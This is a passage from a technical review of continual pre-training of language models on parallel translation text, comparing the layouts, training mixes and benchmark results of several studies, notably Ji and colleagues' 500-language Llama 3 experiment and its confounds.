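The only difference is that the model can use the English text when it predicts the Swahili. If it gives "alfajiri" a probability of 0.001 from the Swahili words alone and 0.5 when it can also use "dawn", the loss on that word falls from 6.9 to 0.7.

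A single pair is not enough to determine which English word corresponds to which Swahili word. Over thousands of pairs, "dawn" and "alfajiri" keep occurring together while the words around them change, so connecting the two lowers the loss consistently.

The order of the two sentences also matters. Putting English first trains the model to write Swahili, while putting Swahili first trains it to understand Swahili well enough to write English, which is usually the easier skill.

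The English side of the parallel text also takes up training tokens. Nguyen and colleagues collected 26 billion tokens of parallel text, of which 8.8 billion, or 34%, are English that the base model could mostly predict already. Training on that English may still be useful if it helps the model keep its English ability.

### Four layouts

Research teams write out the pairs in different ways. The table puts the same example into each layout.

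| Team | One pair | What follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | `[eng_Latn]: The boat left at dawn. [swa_Latn]: Mashua iliondoka alfajiri.` | A line break and further pairs in the same two languages, ten in all |
| Nguyen and colleagues | `English: The boat left at dawn.` and, on a new line, `Swahili: Mashua iliondoka alfajiri.` | An end-of-text marker |
| Li and colleagues | `English: The boat left at dawn. Swahili: Mashua iliondoka alfajiri.` | No stated marker |
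| Alastruey and colleagues | `Translate The boat left at dawn. from English into Swahili: Mashua iliondoka alfajiri.` | Other short documents, packed together to fill the sequence |

Ji and colleagues join ten sentence pairs into each pseudo-document because very little public text has aligned translations of whole documents. They chose ten with a Chinese idiom for fast reading in mind, "one glance, ten lines". Each pseudo-document uses only two languages, so the model does not have to switch between many. The ten sentences are usually unrelated, so the earlier pairs give little help with the meaning of the next, but they make the sequence look like a few-shot translation prompt with up to nine solved examples. A model trained this way has therefore practised something close to the usual Flores-200 test.

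Nguyen and colleagues randomize the order of the two languages, so their model learns to translate in both directions. The end-of-text marker trains it to stop after one translation. Li and colleagues suspect that their layout caused the language mixing in their models' translations, but they did not test this, since all their bilingual models used that layout.

Alastruey and colleagues write each translation pair as an instruction and use ordinary English names for languages, such as "Twi (Akuapem dialect)". They also put the language's name before each monolingual document so that the model connects the name with the language. Unlike the other three teams, they started from an instruction-tuned model, and their layout resembles a user's request.

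The language labels in a prompt can greatly affect translation quality. Briakou and colleagues tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on translation from English into 44 languages. Without solved examples, its average chrF score was 31.1 with English labels such as "French:" and 45.0 with labels in the target language, such as "Français:". Most of the gain came from PaLM writing in the right language more often, 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five solved examples, it scored 50.3 with either kind of label. A few-shot test can therefore fail to reveal a weakness that users would notice when they type a request without examples.

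The four teams also differ in base model, languages and amount of text, so their results can't show which layout is best.

### Earlier uses of parallel text

Researchers were adding translations to pre-training before chatbots became popular. XLM, a 2019 encoder model, represents text as numbers but does not generate it. To train it, researchers joined a sentence to its translation, hid some of the words in both, and had the model predict them using context from either language.

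*PARADISE* (Reid and Artetxe, 2021) trained a model to generate a sentence's translation from a corrupted version of the sentence, for example one with some words hidden. It also replaced some words with their dictionary translations. The model scored 2 BLEU points higher on translation than one given the same parallel text only in later fine-tuning.

The closest forerunner of CPT on parallel text is *nmT5* (Kale, Siddhant and colleagues, 2021), which trained two sizes of mT5, a multilingual Google model, for another 100,000 steps, with translation making up 10% of the data. The scores below are averages over four tasks: answering questions, interpreting commands, finding names and summarising.

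| Model | Before | After more monolingual training | After training with 10% translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 46.3 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| 3.7 billion parameters | 56.7 | not reported | 57.6 |

Longer training alone accounted for 3.2 of the smaller model's 7.2-point gain. Without a control for training length, those points would have been attributed to parallel text. Parallel text helped when the model was trained to predict the whole translation. Training it to fill in hidden words across a sentence pair, as XLM did, scored 49.7, barely above monolingual training.

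The larger model gained only 0.9 points, and Kale and colleagues concluded that bigger models may need parallel text less. But this depends on the task, because when they fine-tuned the larger model on only 100 labelled questions, parallel text raised its question-answering score from 45.0 to 57.2. Most recent CPT experiments use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, about twice the size of Kale's larger model, so on this evidence parallel text might help them little on ordinary tests.

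"Monolingual" web text used to train models usually contains some translations. Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training data and found more than 30 million sentence pairs, included by accident, that link English with 44 other languages. Only 0.34% of the training examples contained one. Languages with less text also had fewer of these translations (a correlation of 0.94).

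To measure the effect, the researchers trained small versions of PaLM from scratch, with and without the training examples that contained translations. The scores are BLEU for translation into English, with five example translations in the prompt.

| Model and source languages | With accidental translations | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, French, German, Spanish and Italian | 14.8 | 8.9 |
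| 8 billion parameters, the same four | 30.4 | 27.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, 29 low-resource languages | 6.6 | 5.0 |

Here "low-resource" describes languages with few monolingual examples in PaLM's data, including Hindi, Greek and Thai. The effect shrinks as the model grows, as Kale and colleagues also found. Both model sizes were trained on the same number of examples, which was probably too few for the larger one.

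A base model such as Llama was almost certainly trained on some accidental translation pairs, so an experiment "without parallel data" shows what happens when no more are added. Li and colleagues removed from their monolingual text every document in which a program detected more than one language.

### What the pairs might teach

If parallel text improves translation, a model trained on translation pairs should score higher on Flores-200 than one trained on the same number of monolingual tokens. The token counts must match because adding pairs on top of the monolingual text also adds more text, which could itself raise the score.

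A more ambitious hypothesis is that translation pairs connect a language the model handles poorly to what it learned in English. If so, the model should also improve on tests that involve no translation, such as answering questions about a Swahili passage or sorting Swahili sentences by topic. Gains in a related language missing from the pairs would be stronger evidence, because the model could not have achieved them by learning word matches from the pairs.

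Alternatively, the model may mainly get practice at translating. It would learn to recognise the labels, write in the requested language and stop at the right point, which would raise its translation score without adding much knowledge of the language. Flores-200 scores would then rise while scores on the other tests stayed flat or fell, and the gain would be largest for prompts that resemble the training layout.

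## The 500-language experiment, with and without parallel text

In 2025, Ji and colleagues used training text in more than 500 languages to test whether parallel text improves a model's abilities beyond translation. They started with two of Meta's 8-billion-parameter base models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and trained two versions of each through continual pre-training (CPT), one with parallel text in the training data and one without.

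The researchers conclude that parallel text tends to improve multilingual performance, particularly in low-resource languages. The models' translation scores rose a great deal, but their other scores rose much less or fell. The experiment's design makes it hard to tell how much of any gain came from the parallel text.

### The two training mixes

The bilingual mix is the monolingual mix with parallel text added. The table gives the size of each component in billions of words, counted by splitting the text at spaces.

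| Ingredient | Words (billions) | Share of monolingual mix | Share of bilingual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual text | 76.3 | 38.9% | 26.3% |
| Programming code | 43.5 | 22.1% | 15.0% |
| Scientific papers, nearly all English | 38.3 | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| Instructions with responses | 33.1 | 16.8% | 11.4% |
| Books | 5.2 | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Parallel text | 93.7 | none | 32.3% |
| Total | 196.3 or 290.0 | 100% | 100% |

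Less than 40% of the monolingual mix is ordinary monolingual text. The mix includes code because other researchers had found that it helps with reasoning. The instructions come from two public multilingual collections, xP3x and the Aya collection.

Ji and colleagues repeated text in small languages to give those languages more weight. The 210 languages in the lowest tier, each with under 1 million words, together have 98 million words of monolingual text, which the mixes include 50 times. Monolingual text in the next tier appears 20 times, and English monolingual text is cut to a tenth. In the parallel text, pairs with under 1 million words appear ten times, and pairs with over 1 billion are cut to a tenth or less. By Longpre and colleagues' formula for repeated text, fifty passes over the monolingual text may be worth only about two.

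Each training step used 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The monolingual runs lasted 25,000 steps (419 billion tokens) and the bilingual runs 40,000 steps (671 billion). Both totals equal a little over two tokens per word of training data, so each run was probably about one pass through its mix. If so, the bilingual models were trained on all the monolingual models' data plus the parallel text. The team updated all the models' parameters but kept the original vocabulary. The work took more than 800,000 GPU hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland.

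The team then compared the four new models with their base models and about two dozen other models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. They used 12 tests of seven abilities: translation, topic classification, commonsense reasoning, judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, summarising and mathematics.

### Translation

The table shows average scores in the low-resource group for the tests that cover the most languages. The translation scores are chrF++ on Flores-200, and the other two are percentages of correct answers.

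| Model | English to others | Others to English | Taxi1500 | SIB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 25.84 | 45.72 | 23.61 | 65.53 |
| Llama 3, monolingual mix | 41.29 | 53.16 | 22.16 | 62.34 |
| Llama 3, bilingual mix | 45.22 | 56.69 | 26.72 | 39.65 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 26.46 | 46.13 | 22.02 | 63.17 |
| Llama 3.1, monolingual mix | 40.32 | 50.34 | 19.62 | 26.17 |
| Llama 3.1, bilingual mix | 45.07 | 55.84 | 25.42 | 63.33 |

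Further training improved translation substantially, and in three of the four comparisons most of the gain came without parallel text. For translation from English, the monolingual mix raised Llama 3's score by 15.5 points and the bilingual mix raised it by 19.4, so the monolingual mix accounted for about four fifths of the gain. For translation into English, it accounted for two thirds. With Llama 3.1, the shares were about three quarters from English and a little over two fifths into English.

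The bilingual mix still did better in all four comparisons, by 3.5 to 5.5 points. Models trained on it also had the best translation scores in the study. For translation from English, the strongest outside model was the instruction-tuned version of Lu and colleagues' LLaMAX built on Llama 2, which scored 30.45.

These percentage gains depend on the measure. Across all languages, the bilingual mix raised Llama 3's score for translation from English by 142% in BLEU but by 75% in chrF++.

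The next table breaks down Llama 3's chrF++ scores for translation from English by the five language groups that Ji and colleagues report.

| Group | Base | Monolingual mix | Bilingual mix | Bilingual minus monolingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40.03 | 51.45 | 55.19 | 3.7 |
| Medium-high | 26.96 | 39.37 | 43.49 | 4.1 |
| Medium | 26.59 | 39.56 | 43.74 | 4.2 |
| Medium-low | 28.89 | 42.93 | 47.00 | 4.1 |
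| Low | 25.84 | 41.29 | 45.22 | 3.9 |
| All languages | 24.08 | 38.34 | 42.15 | 3.8 |

The last column is nearly constant, so the bilingual mix added about as much in French and German as in the languages with the least text. This does not fit the claim that parallel text helps low-resource languages in particular. The same holds for translation into English, where the differences range from 3.2 to 4.0 points. Only the Llama 3.1 models tended to gain more in the low group, mainly in translation into English, where the bilingual mix added 5.5 points for the low group and 4.1 for the high group.

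Whether the gap between the high and low groups narrowed depends on the measure. In chrF++, it shrank from 14.2 points with the base model to 10.0 with the bilingual mix. In BLEU, it grew from 10.3 to 12.3 because the high group gained 17.5 points and the low group 15.5. Both groups improved a lot on both measures. For translation into English, the gap shrank on both measures.

### Which languages count as low-resource

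In the table above, all five language groups have a higher average than the full set of languages, for each of the three models. If each language belonged to exactly one group, the overall average would lie between the highest and lowest group averages. So the groups either leave out languages with poor scores or count some languages more than once.

The paper's list of language tiers has a sixth category, "unseen", for 393 languages that the team did not train on. It includes Bemba, Kamba, Buginese and Ayacucho Quechua, which are all in Flores-200. These languages seem to lower the overall average without appearing in any of the five groups. The groups also seem to overlap. On one of the summarising tests, the high and medium-high averages are identical to the second decimal place for every model, as are the medium-low and low averages, which would not happen if the groups were separate.

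Flores-200 labels Swahili and Standard Arabic "swh" and "arb", which the tier list places among the languages with under 1 million words. But most of the Swahili and Arabic text that the team collected carries the more general codes "swa" and "ara", which are in the medium-high tier. Sorting the Flores-200 languages by this list therefore counts Arabic as a language with almost no text.

The "low-resource" label also covers different languages on some tests. In XStoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story, Llama 3's low-resource average is 53.44. That is exactly the mean of its scores in Basque (55.79) and Burmese (51.09), which are both in the medium-high tier on the tier list.

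In the earlier EMMA-500 paper, Ji and colleagues reported that Llama 3 8B averaged 43.72 over all languages when translating into English, the same figure as in the 2025 paper. But its low-resource average was 34.65 in the earlier paper and 45.72 in the 2025 paper. The model and the test had not changed, so the 11-point difference comes from which languages were counted as low-resource, even though the 2025 paper describes its groups as those of the earlier one.

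The "low-resource" results are therefore closer to averages over a broad mixture of languages. Translation still improved in every group, but the results are weak evidence about languages with under a million words of text, and they probably make those languages look better served than they are.

### Topic classification

On Taxi1500, the bilingual mix gave the best score with both base models, as Ji and colleagues had hoped, while the monolingual mix lowered it slightly. But the top score in the low-resource group, 26.72%, is about what a model would get by answering "recommendation" for every Bible verse. The next-best scores are no better evidence of understanding. MaLA-500, an earlier 500-language model built on Llama 2, scored 24.76% in the low-resource group and had the highest average across all languages, 25.27%. Yet it scored only 6.64 chrF++ when translating from English, which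 means it could hardly write these languages.

In the high-resource group, where Llama 3 did classify some verses by their content, its score fell from 32.43% to 23.13% with the monolingual mix and to 29.53% with the bilingual one.

The SIB-200 results are stranger, because a different mix caused the large drop in each model. With Llama 3, the bilingual mix cut the low-resource score from 65.53% to 39.65%, while the monolingual mix lowered it by only three points. With Llama 3.1, the bilingual mix left the score unchanged, and the monolingual mix cut it from 63.17% to 26.17%. If parallel text were the cause, the bilingual mix should have produced the large drop in both models.

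After training, Llama 3.1 probably answered "science/technology" nearly every time, which would explain why it scored between 25.3% and 26.2% in every group, from the best resourced to the worst. The base model had scored between 63% and 71%. Llama 3 with the bilingual mix also scored about the same in every group, between 37% and 40%, so it may have favoured a few labels. If so, the training changed how probable the model finds certain English words after the prompt, and the scores are weak evidence of whether it can read a news sentence in Wolof. Counting how often each model gave each label would settle this, and anyone with the hardware can do it because the team has released the models.

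Ji and colleagues report the reversal without offering a cause, and write that the data mix and training strategy need deeper analysis.

With the bilingual mix, Llama 3.1's score in the high-resource group fell from 70.83% to 59.80%. Its score over all languages, the only bilingual score that looks harmless, rose from 61.42% to 62.07%.

### Reasoning, comprehension, summaries and mathematics

Each of the remaining tests covers 10 to 122 languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all the languages in each test.

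| Test | Llama 3 | Monolingual mix | Bilingual mix | Llama 3.1 | Monolingual mix | Bilingual mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA, choosing a cause or effect | 61.71 | 66.20 | 66.82 | 61.71 | 65.38 | 67.25 |
| XStoryCloze, choosing an ending | 63.41 | 67.36 | 68.35 | 63.58 | 67.64 | 68.47 |
| XNLI, judging whether a sentence follows | 44.97 | 44.15 | 45.15 | 45.62 | 39.98 | 44.67 |
| Belebele, questions on a passage | 40.73 | 39.73 | 39.84 | 45.19 | 38.86 | 37.00 |
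| ARC, school science questions | 34.80 | 33.22 | 34.84 | 34.93 | 34.00 | 34.59 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | 27.45 | 23.53 | 23.49 | 28.36 | 24.95 | 23.85 |

The two commonsense tests are the best evidence that CPT taught the models more than translation, because a model has to understand some of the language to choose the right answers reliably. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. In Estonian, Llama 3's XCOPA score rose from 53.4% to 70.8% with the monolingual mix and 71.4% with the bilingual one. With the same two mixes, its XStoryCloze score rose from 51.1% to 60.7% and 63.0% in Burmese, and from 56.4% to 65.6% and 67.4% in Swahili.

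Most of this gain did not require parallel text, however. With Llama 3, the monolingual mix produced nearly nine tenths of the gain on XCOPA and four fifths on XStoryCloze. The bilingual mix was always ahead, but in most comparisons by only about one point, which is less than the standard error of about two points for a single language on XCOPA.

Quechua is the weakest language in XCOPA, and neither mix helped it. Llama 3 scored 51.2% before training, 54.0% with the monolingual mix and 51.8% with the bilingual mix, all within about two standard errors of guessing.

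CPT changed little on XNLI and the science questions, except that Llama 3.1 fell 5.6 points on XNLI with the monolingual mix. The same model's score collapsed on SIB-200. Both tasks require choosing among fixed labels, so the two failures may have the same cause. All four models scored lower on Belebele after CPT, mostly in English and other strong languages.

Mathematics got worse with both mixes. On MGSM, a set of 250 word problems translated by hand into ten languages, Llama 3 answered about ten fewer problems correctly per language after either kind of training, despite all the code in the mixes. The losses were somewhat smaller when the prompt had the models write out their reasoning first. Llama 3's accuracy then fell from 28.13% to 25.33% with one mix and 26.29% with the other, while Llama 3.1 lost nothing with the monolingual mix and 1.6 points with the bilingual mix. Parallel text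 did not prevent the decline in mathematics, and at most it did slightly more harm to one of the models.

Ji and colleagues contrast these losses with the results for their earlier EMMA-500 model, built from Llama 2, where CPT raised the mathematics score from 6.69% to 17.02% and almost nothing got worse. They suggest that heavily trained models are harder to adapt. Llama 2 was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. They also cite separate work finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. A simpler explanation fits the figures as well. Llama 2 had little mathematical ability to lose, and training on the same sort of text may push any model towards roughly the level that this text supports, which is above Llama 2's original level and below Llama 3's.

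The team scored the models' summaries with two measures of similarity to a human summary. The largest change was on a set of short news articles, where Llama 3's score for similarity of meaning rose from 50.98 to 63.46 with the monolingual mix and 63.18 with the bilingual mix. But Llama 2 had scored 65.35 on the same articles without further training, so the gain mostly corrected an unusual weakness in Llama 3. On a second set, drawn from BBC news, all the scores stayed within two points of the base models'.

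### Rankings by language

Averages can hide differences between languages, so Ji and colleagues also ranked the models in each language. The table shows the percentage of languages in which each model ranked in the top three and, after the slash, in the top ten.

| Model | Belebele | SIB-200 | Taxi1500 | Flores-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 0.8 / 25.4 | 43.4 / 95.6 | 7.2 / 38.2 | 0.0 / 25.1 |
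| Llama 3, monolingual mix | 2.5 / 37.7 | 30.2 / 76.1 | 14.6 / 44.8 | 2.0 / 96.1 |
| Llama 3, bilingual mix | 4.1 / 44.3 | 2.9 / 20.5 | 32.5 / 78.2 | 88.2 / 100.0 |

The bilingual model was in the top three for translation in 88% of languages, so its lead doesn't come from just a few languages. This is the study's most convincing result, and it doesn't depend on how the languages were grouped.

On Belebele, the bilingual model reached the top ten in more languages than its base model did, although its average was lower. The team takes this as a sign that the training helped more languages than it hurt. But ranks don't show the size of a change, and the English score alone fell by 17.8 points. Ranks also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Eleven of the 32 models in the paper's tables derive from Llama 2, and most of those do badly outside the largest languages, so a model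 can climb several places in a language by scoring one or two points above guessing, which is one or two verses on Taxi1500.

### What else differed between the runs

The comparison was meant to isolate parallel text, but the bilingual runs also had 60% more training. With Llama 3, the monolingual run's 419 billion tokens raised the score for translation from English by 3.7 points per 100 billion tokens, and the bilingual run's 252 billion extra tokens raised it by 1.6. For translation into English, the figures are 1.8 and 1.4. The extra tokens therefore raised scores less per token than the first ones, as one would expect from more training of any kind. Longer training on the monolingual mix might have produced the same gain, or a smaller one because it would have had to repeat text the models had already seen. Kale and colleagues found in their own experiment that nearly half of the smaller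 model's improvement came from training longer.

Llama 3.1 shows the opposite pattern only in translation into English, where the monolingual run gained 1.0 point per 100 billion tokens and the extra tokens added 2.2. This is weak evidence for parallel text because the monolingual run is also the one that failed on SIB-200 and slipped on XNLI, so it may simply have been a poor run.

Each combination of base model and mix was run only once, so it is unknown how much the results depend on chance. The closest substitute for a repeated run is the same mix applied to the other base model. Before training, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were 0.4 points apart when translating into English in the low-resource group. After training on the monolingual mix, they were 2.8 points apart, not far below the bilingual mix's 3.5-point advantage over the monolingual mix with Llama 3. For translation from English, the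 two monolingual runs differed by only 1.0 point, while the bilingual mix's advantages with the two base models were 3.9 and 4.8 points. The evidence that the bilingual mix helps is therefore stronger for translation from English than into it.

The parallel text also gave the models new text in small languages. Monolingual text in those languages was repeated up to 50 times in both mixes, so the parallel text may have been the only new material in them in a bilingual run. The team did not train on the same sentences split from their translations and shuffled, so a gain could come from the extra text or from the pairing.

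The prompt for the translation test also favours the bilingual models, because it marks the two languages with codes in square brackets, as their parallel training text did. Some of their advantage may come from familiarity with this format, but that can't be the main reason for the overall gains, since the monolingual models had not trained on it and still improved by 13.9 to 15.5 points when translating from English. Formats can matter a great deal. The Llama 3 version of LLaMAX, which had also had CPT with parallel text, scored 4.93 from English under this prompt and 28.94 after instruction tuning.

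The monolingual mix may contain some translations. Ji and colleagues describe their first EMMA-500 model as trained only on monolingual text, but a footnote in the earlier paper mentions that its training data included parallel text other than Flores. The 2025 mixes follow a similar recipe. If the monolingual mix contains translations, the difference in results between the two mixes understates the effect of parallel text.

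### The team's own reservations

Ji and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They note that averages over languages can hide strong results in some and poor ones in others, that translated tests can distort the scores, and that the models are weak in mathematics and reading comprehension. They used no human judges because qualified speakers of hundreds of languages are too hard to find and too expensive, and because people's ratings vary. They also avoided using language models as judges because these often disagree with people in multilingual settings. They did not work with any of the communities whose languages they trained on. They say the models are not ready for real use because they have had no safety testing.

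The paper's question-and-answer appendix defends testing models on languages that their developers never claimed to support. It argues that no standard exists for a fair comparison, and that the results show how well a model copes with languages it wasn't built for. That is reasonable for comparing the models, but it gives a model trained on 500 languages an advantage in the rankings.

They chose the proportions of the two mixes by experience and intuition, because a systematic search for the best mix would take thousands of training runs and tens of millions of GPU hours, which was beyond their compute budget. The missing control was one more run of the monolingual mix for 40,000 steps. Going by the number of tokens, it would have taken about 250,000 GPU hours, a little under a third of what the whole project used.

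## Parallel against monolingual text at equal budgets

Ji and colleagues trained their bilingual models for 60% longer than their monolingual ones, so their results mix the effect of parallel text with the effect of more training. Two other studies used equal or nearly equal amounts of text and found opposite effects on translation. In February 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that parallel text beat monolingual text by seven to eight BLEU points. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had reported that parallel text severely harmed translation quality.

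### Ten languages and five mixes

Nguyen and colleagues tried to teach ten languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Khmer, Tamil and Chinese, to OLMo 2, the English-only base model whose tokenizer splits Burmese so finely. They cut the training text into blocks of 262,144 tokens. Every fourth block was replay, drawn from the English web pages, scientific papers and mathematics in OLMo 2's original training data. The runs differed only in the other three blocks, which held monolingual text, parallel text, or equal amounts of both, with the parallel text first, last or spread evenly.

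The team trained the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on each of the five mixes for 10 billion tokens. The translation scores below are BLEU on Flores-200, averaged over the ten languages. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. In PAWS-X, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, so guessing gives about 50%. The team ran it only in English and Chinese.

| New text | From English | Into English | XNLI | XCOPA | PAWS-X |
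|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual only | 12.51 | 14.50 | 43.28 | 62.73 | 52.75 |
| Half parallel, spread evenly | 23.69 | 25.63 | 43.28 | 62.33 | 57.30 |
| Half parallel, placed first | 19.00 | 20.85 | 44.81 | 62.33 | 54.88 |
| Half parallel, placed last | 22.96 | 26.55 | 42.84 | 62.37 | 55.68 |
| Parallel only | 24.12 | 26.24 | 44.09 | 61.67 | 57.23 |

(The paper's summary table gives 22.69 for translation from English with parallel text last, but its ten language scores average 22.96.)

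Parallel text nearly doubled translation scores, and half as much of it, spread evenly, gave about 95% of the gain. Scores on XCOPA, a commonsense benchmark, hardly changed, and XNLI scores changed by at most two points with no clear pattern. Nguyen's team chose the parallel-only mix because no other mix beat it by a statistically significant margin on translation or XNLI.

They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version for 34.7 billion tokens, once with monolingual text and once with parallel text. Their whole parallel collection is 26 billion tokens, three quarters of that total. The third row of the next table is a control.

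| New text | From English | Into English | XNLI | XCOPA | PAWS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual only | 24.17 | 30.15 | 45.73 | 70.30 | 60.08 |
| Parallel only | 31.12 | 38.04 | 45.40 | 70.20 | 64.70 |
| Parallel, with the translations replaced | 22.03 | 23.19 | 46.13 | 69.83 | 62.45 |

Switching from monolingual to parallel text improved the larger model's translation by 7.0 points from English and 7.9 points into English, even though the parallel run had less room for text in the ten languages. A third of its tokens were English, leaving 17.2 billion in the ten languages, while the monolingual run had room for 26 billion.

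The result also compares well with those of models trained for much longer. Sailor 2, an 8-billion-parameter model built by training a multilingual base model on another 500 billion tokens, scores 31.09 and 36.37 on the same translation test. It is ahead on XCOPA, with 74.50.

Outside translation, parallel text improved scores only on PAWS-X, and the control with no real translations produced about half of that improvement. The tables omit OLMo 2's results from before CPT, so they can't show whether CPT made its English worse.

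### The same text without the pairing

The control kept the English sentences and the layout but replaced each translation with unrelated text. Translation scores then fell below those of the monolingual run, by 2 points from English and 7 points into English. So the gain depended on real translations, not on the layout or the extra English. But the control is harsh, because it trains the model on about 400 million English sentences followed by unrelated text, which teaches it not to translate.

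A milder control uses the same sentences but separates them from their translations. Iyer, Malik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Quality or Quantity?* with 11 Indigenous languages of the Americas, including Quechua, Aymara and Shipibo-Konibo. They trained Llama 3 8B on up to 13 million sentences (730 million tokens), then fine-tuned every version on the same 500,000 translation examples. The scores are chrF++ for translation from Spanish.

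| Continual pre-training | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8 |
| Monolingual text, plus the Indigenous side of the pairs | 15.6 |
| Monolingual text, plus joined pairs | 17.2 |

The model did clearly worse when trained on both sides of each pair as separate, shuffled sentences than when trained on joined pairs, so the extra Spanish and English text did not cause the gain. Joined pairs began to help consistently only at about 5 million sentences, or 300 million tokens. In a repeat with four languages of north-east India, the advantage faded once fine-tuning used more than about 500,000 examples. All these scores are very low, and few readers of Quechua could probably use text that scores 17.2.

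Kondo, Utsuro and Nagata (2024), in *Enhancing Translation Accuracy of Large Language Models through Continual Pre-Training*, ran a similar test on a 3.8-billion-parameter model already trained on Japanese and English. They continued its training on 20.8 million sentence pairs, varied only the arrangement of the sentences, and then fine-tuned each version on a small set of professional translations. The scores are average BLEU.

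| Arrangement during CPT | English to Japanese | Japanese to English |
|---|---|---|
| English, then its Japanese translation | 15.4 | 7.8 |
| Japanese, then its English translation | 7.3 | 17.0 |
| Half the pairs in each order | 14.7 | 15.9 |
| Each language kept apart | 6.3 | 7.9 |

Joined pairs helped more than separated sentences only when the model translated in the direction in which it had read them. In the other direction, the two helped about equally. A model that has to translate both ways therefore needs pairs in both orders, though using half the pairs in each order lowered scores by about one point in either direction.

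Nguyen and colleagues also applied the logit lens to their two larger models on a Chinese fill-in-the-blank task. In the late layers, the parallel-only model gave English words higher probabilities than the monolingual model did and switched to Chinese more gradually. The team suggests that this reflects stronger cross-lingual transfer. But about half of the tokens in the parallel run were English, counting replay, compared with a quarter in the monolingual run. That alone could make English words more probable, and the team did not apply the lens to the control model, which had trained on the same English.

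### Parallel text first, last or throughout

Earlier teams differed on whether to train on parallel text first or last. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Fujii and colleagues (2024) adapted Llama 2 to Japanese by training it on 22 million sentence pairs and then on monolingual text, assuming the pairs would ease the change from English. ALMA, a translation model also built on Llama 2, was trained on monolingual text first because its developers argued that a model must become proficient in a language before translations can help. ALMA's parallel stage was a short fine-tuning on about 60,000 sentences, so it is only a loose precedent for placing billions of parallel tokens last.

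*Multilingual Machine Translation with Open Large Language Models at Practical Scale* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes two more training recipes. Guo and colleagues (2024) did continual pre-training on monolingual text, then on parallel text, and then fine-tuned the model. The developers of Tower, a translation model for ten languages, used a mix of two thirds monolingual text and one third parallel text throughout.

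In Nguyen's five-mix experiment, putting the parallel text last rather than first improved translation by 4.0 points from English and 5.7 points into English. A likely reason is that the model trained on parallel text first forgot part of what it had learned from the pairs during the final 3.75 billion tokens of monolingual text. Spreading the pairs evenly worked about as well as putting them last. The experiment compared the orders only on the 1-billion-parameter model. The better order may also depend on the starting point. When Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, putting the paired stage first gave the best translations, although models trained only on pairs had very unstable BLEU scores.

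### Thirty-six short runs

Li and colleagues trained 36 models, one for each combination of three base models, three language groups and four kinds of text. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and Viking 7B, which was originally trained mostly on Nordic languages, English and code. The text was monolingual or parallel, each with or without programming code. The language groups came from an earlier study that classified languages as "altruistic", "selfish" or "stagnant" according to whether training on them helped other languages, only themselves, or none.

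Each run trained the model for two passes over about 100 million words of text covering one group of four or five languages. For every language except Wolof, including English, the monolingual text contains about as many words as the parallel text. Wolof has 13.6 million words in the parallel text but only 0.55 million in the monolingual text.

The table shows Llama 3.1's BLEU scores for translation into English, without code. The high-resource group has only Chinese and German, and the other two groups have six languages each.

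| Group | Base model | Monolingual | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 27.97 | 25.52 | 7.47 |
| Medium | 17.46 | 18.59 | 2.57 |
| Low | 9.59 | 15.27 | 0.71 |

Monolingual training narrowed the gap between the high and low groups from 18.4 points to 10.3, and about 70% of the narrowing came from gains in the low group. Zulu, for example, rose from 8.73 to 20.72. After parallel training the gap was smaller still, at 6.8 points, because translation scores had collapsed in every group.

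### Translations that run on

Most of the collapse seems to come from language mixing. In one published example, the model had to translate a sentence about two actors' award nominations into German. It wrote a sound translation, then what looks like a web page about another film, then a passage in Kyrgyz. The output scored 2.72 BLEU. The monolingual model stopped after its translation and scored 29.91.

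The switch to Kyrgyz matches the order of that model's training pairs, in which German sentences came before their Kyrgyz translations. The order also matches in the other published examples, where a translation into Chinese ran on into Marathi and translations into English ran on into Khmer or Kyrgyz. The model seems to have continued its own finished translation as though it were the first half of a new pair.

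If so, the damage should be worst in languages that usually came first in the training pairs, and the per-language scores fit this. The table shows Llama 3.1's average BLEU for translation from English, sorted by each language's place in the pairs. This order assumes that the team trained on each pair in the order it lists the languages.

| Place in the training pairs | Languages | Monolingual | Parallel |
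|---|---|---|---|
| Always or almost always first | Chinese, Cebuano, Belarusian | 17.4 | 1.5 |
| Mostly second | German | 24.8 | 8.4 |
| Always second | Ten others, including Thai, Zulu and Khmer | 8.1 | 3.7 |

The model trained on parallel text scored 9% as high as the monolingual model in the first group and 46% as high in the last group. The base model, Llama 3.1, can't be used for comparison in this direction because its published scores appear to be in the wrong rows, with a BLEU of 22.51 for Bambara and 1.37 for Danish.

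Translation into English fits the pattern too. English came first in nearly all the pairs, so the models had little practice in translating into it. Only Cebuano and Belarusian ever came before English, and they scored 8.12 and 5.36 when Llama 3.1 translated from them. The ten languages that only followed English scored 2.67 or less, although Marathi and Thai had started level with Cebuano. This is as expected from Kondo's experiment, in which pairs in one order did not improve translation in the other. Run-on output and practice in only one direction therefore seem to be overlapping problems.

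Llama 2 with the "altruistic" languages was the one parallel run that translated as well as its monolingual counterpart. The two models' scores are within two points of each other in all 26 translation directions. Models trained on such different text usually differ more, so the published table may list the same kind of model twice. With code added, the same combination translated worse after parallel training than after monolingual training, as in the other parallel runs.

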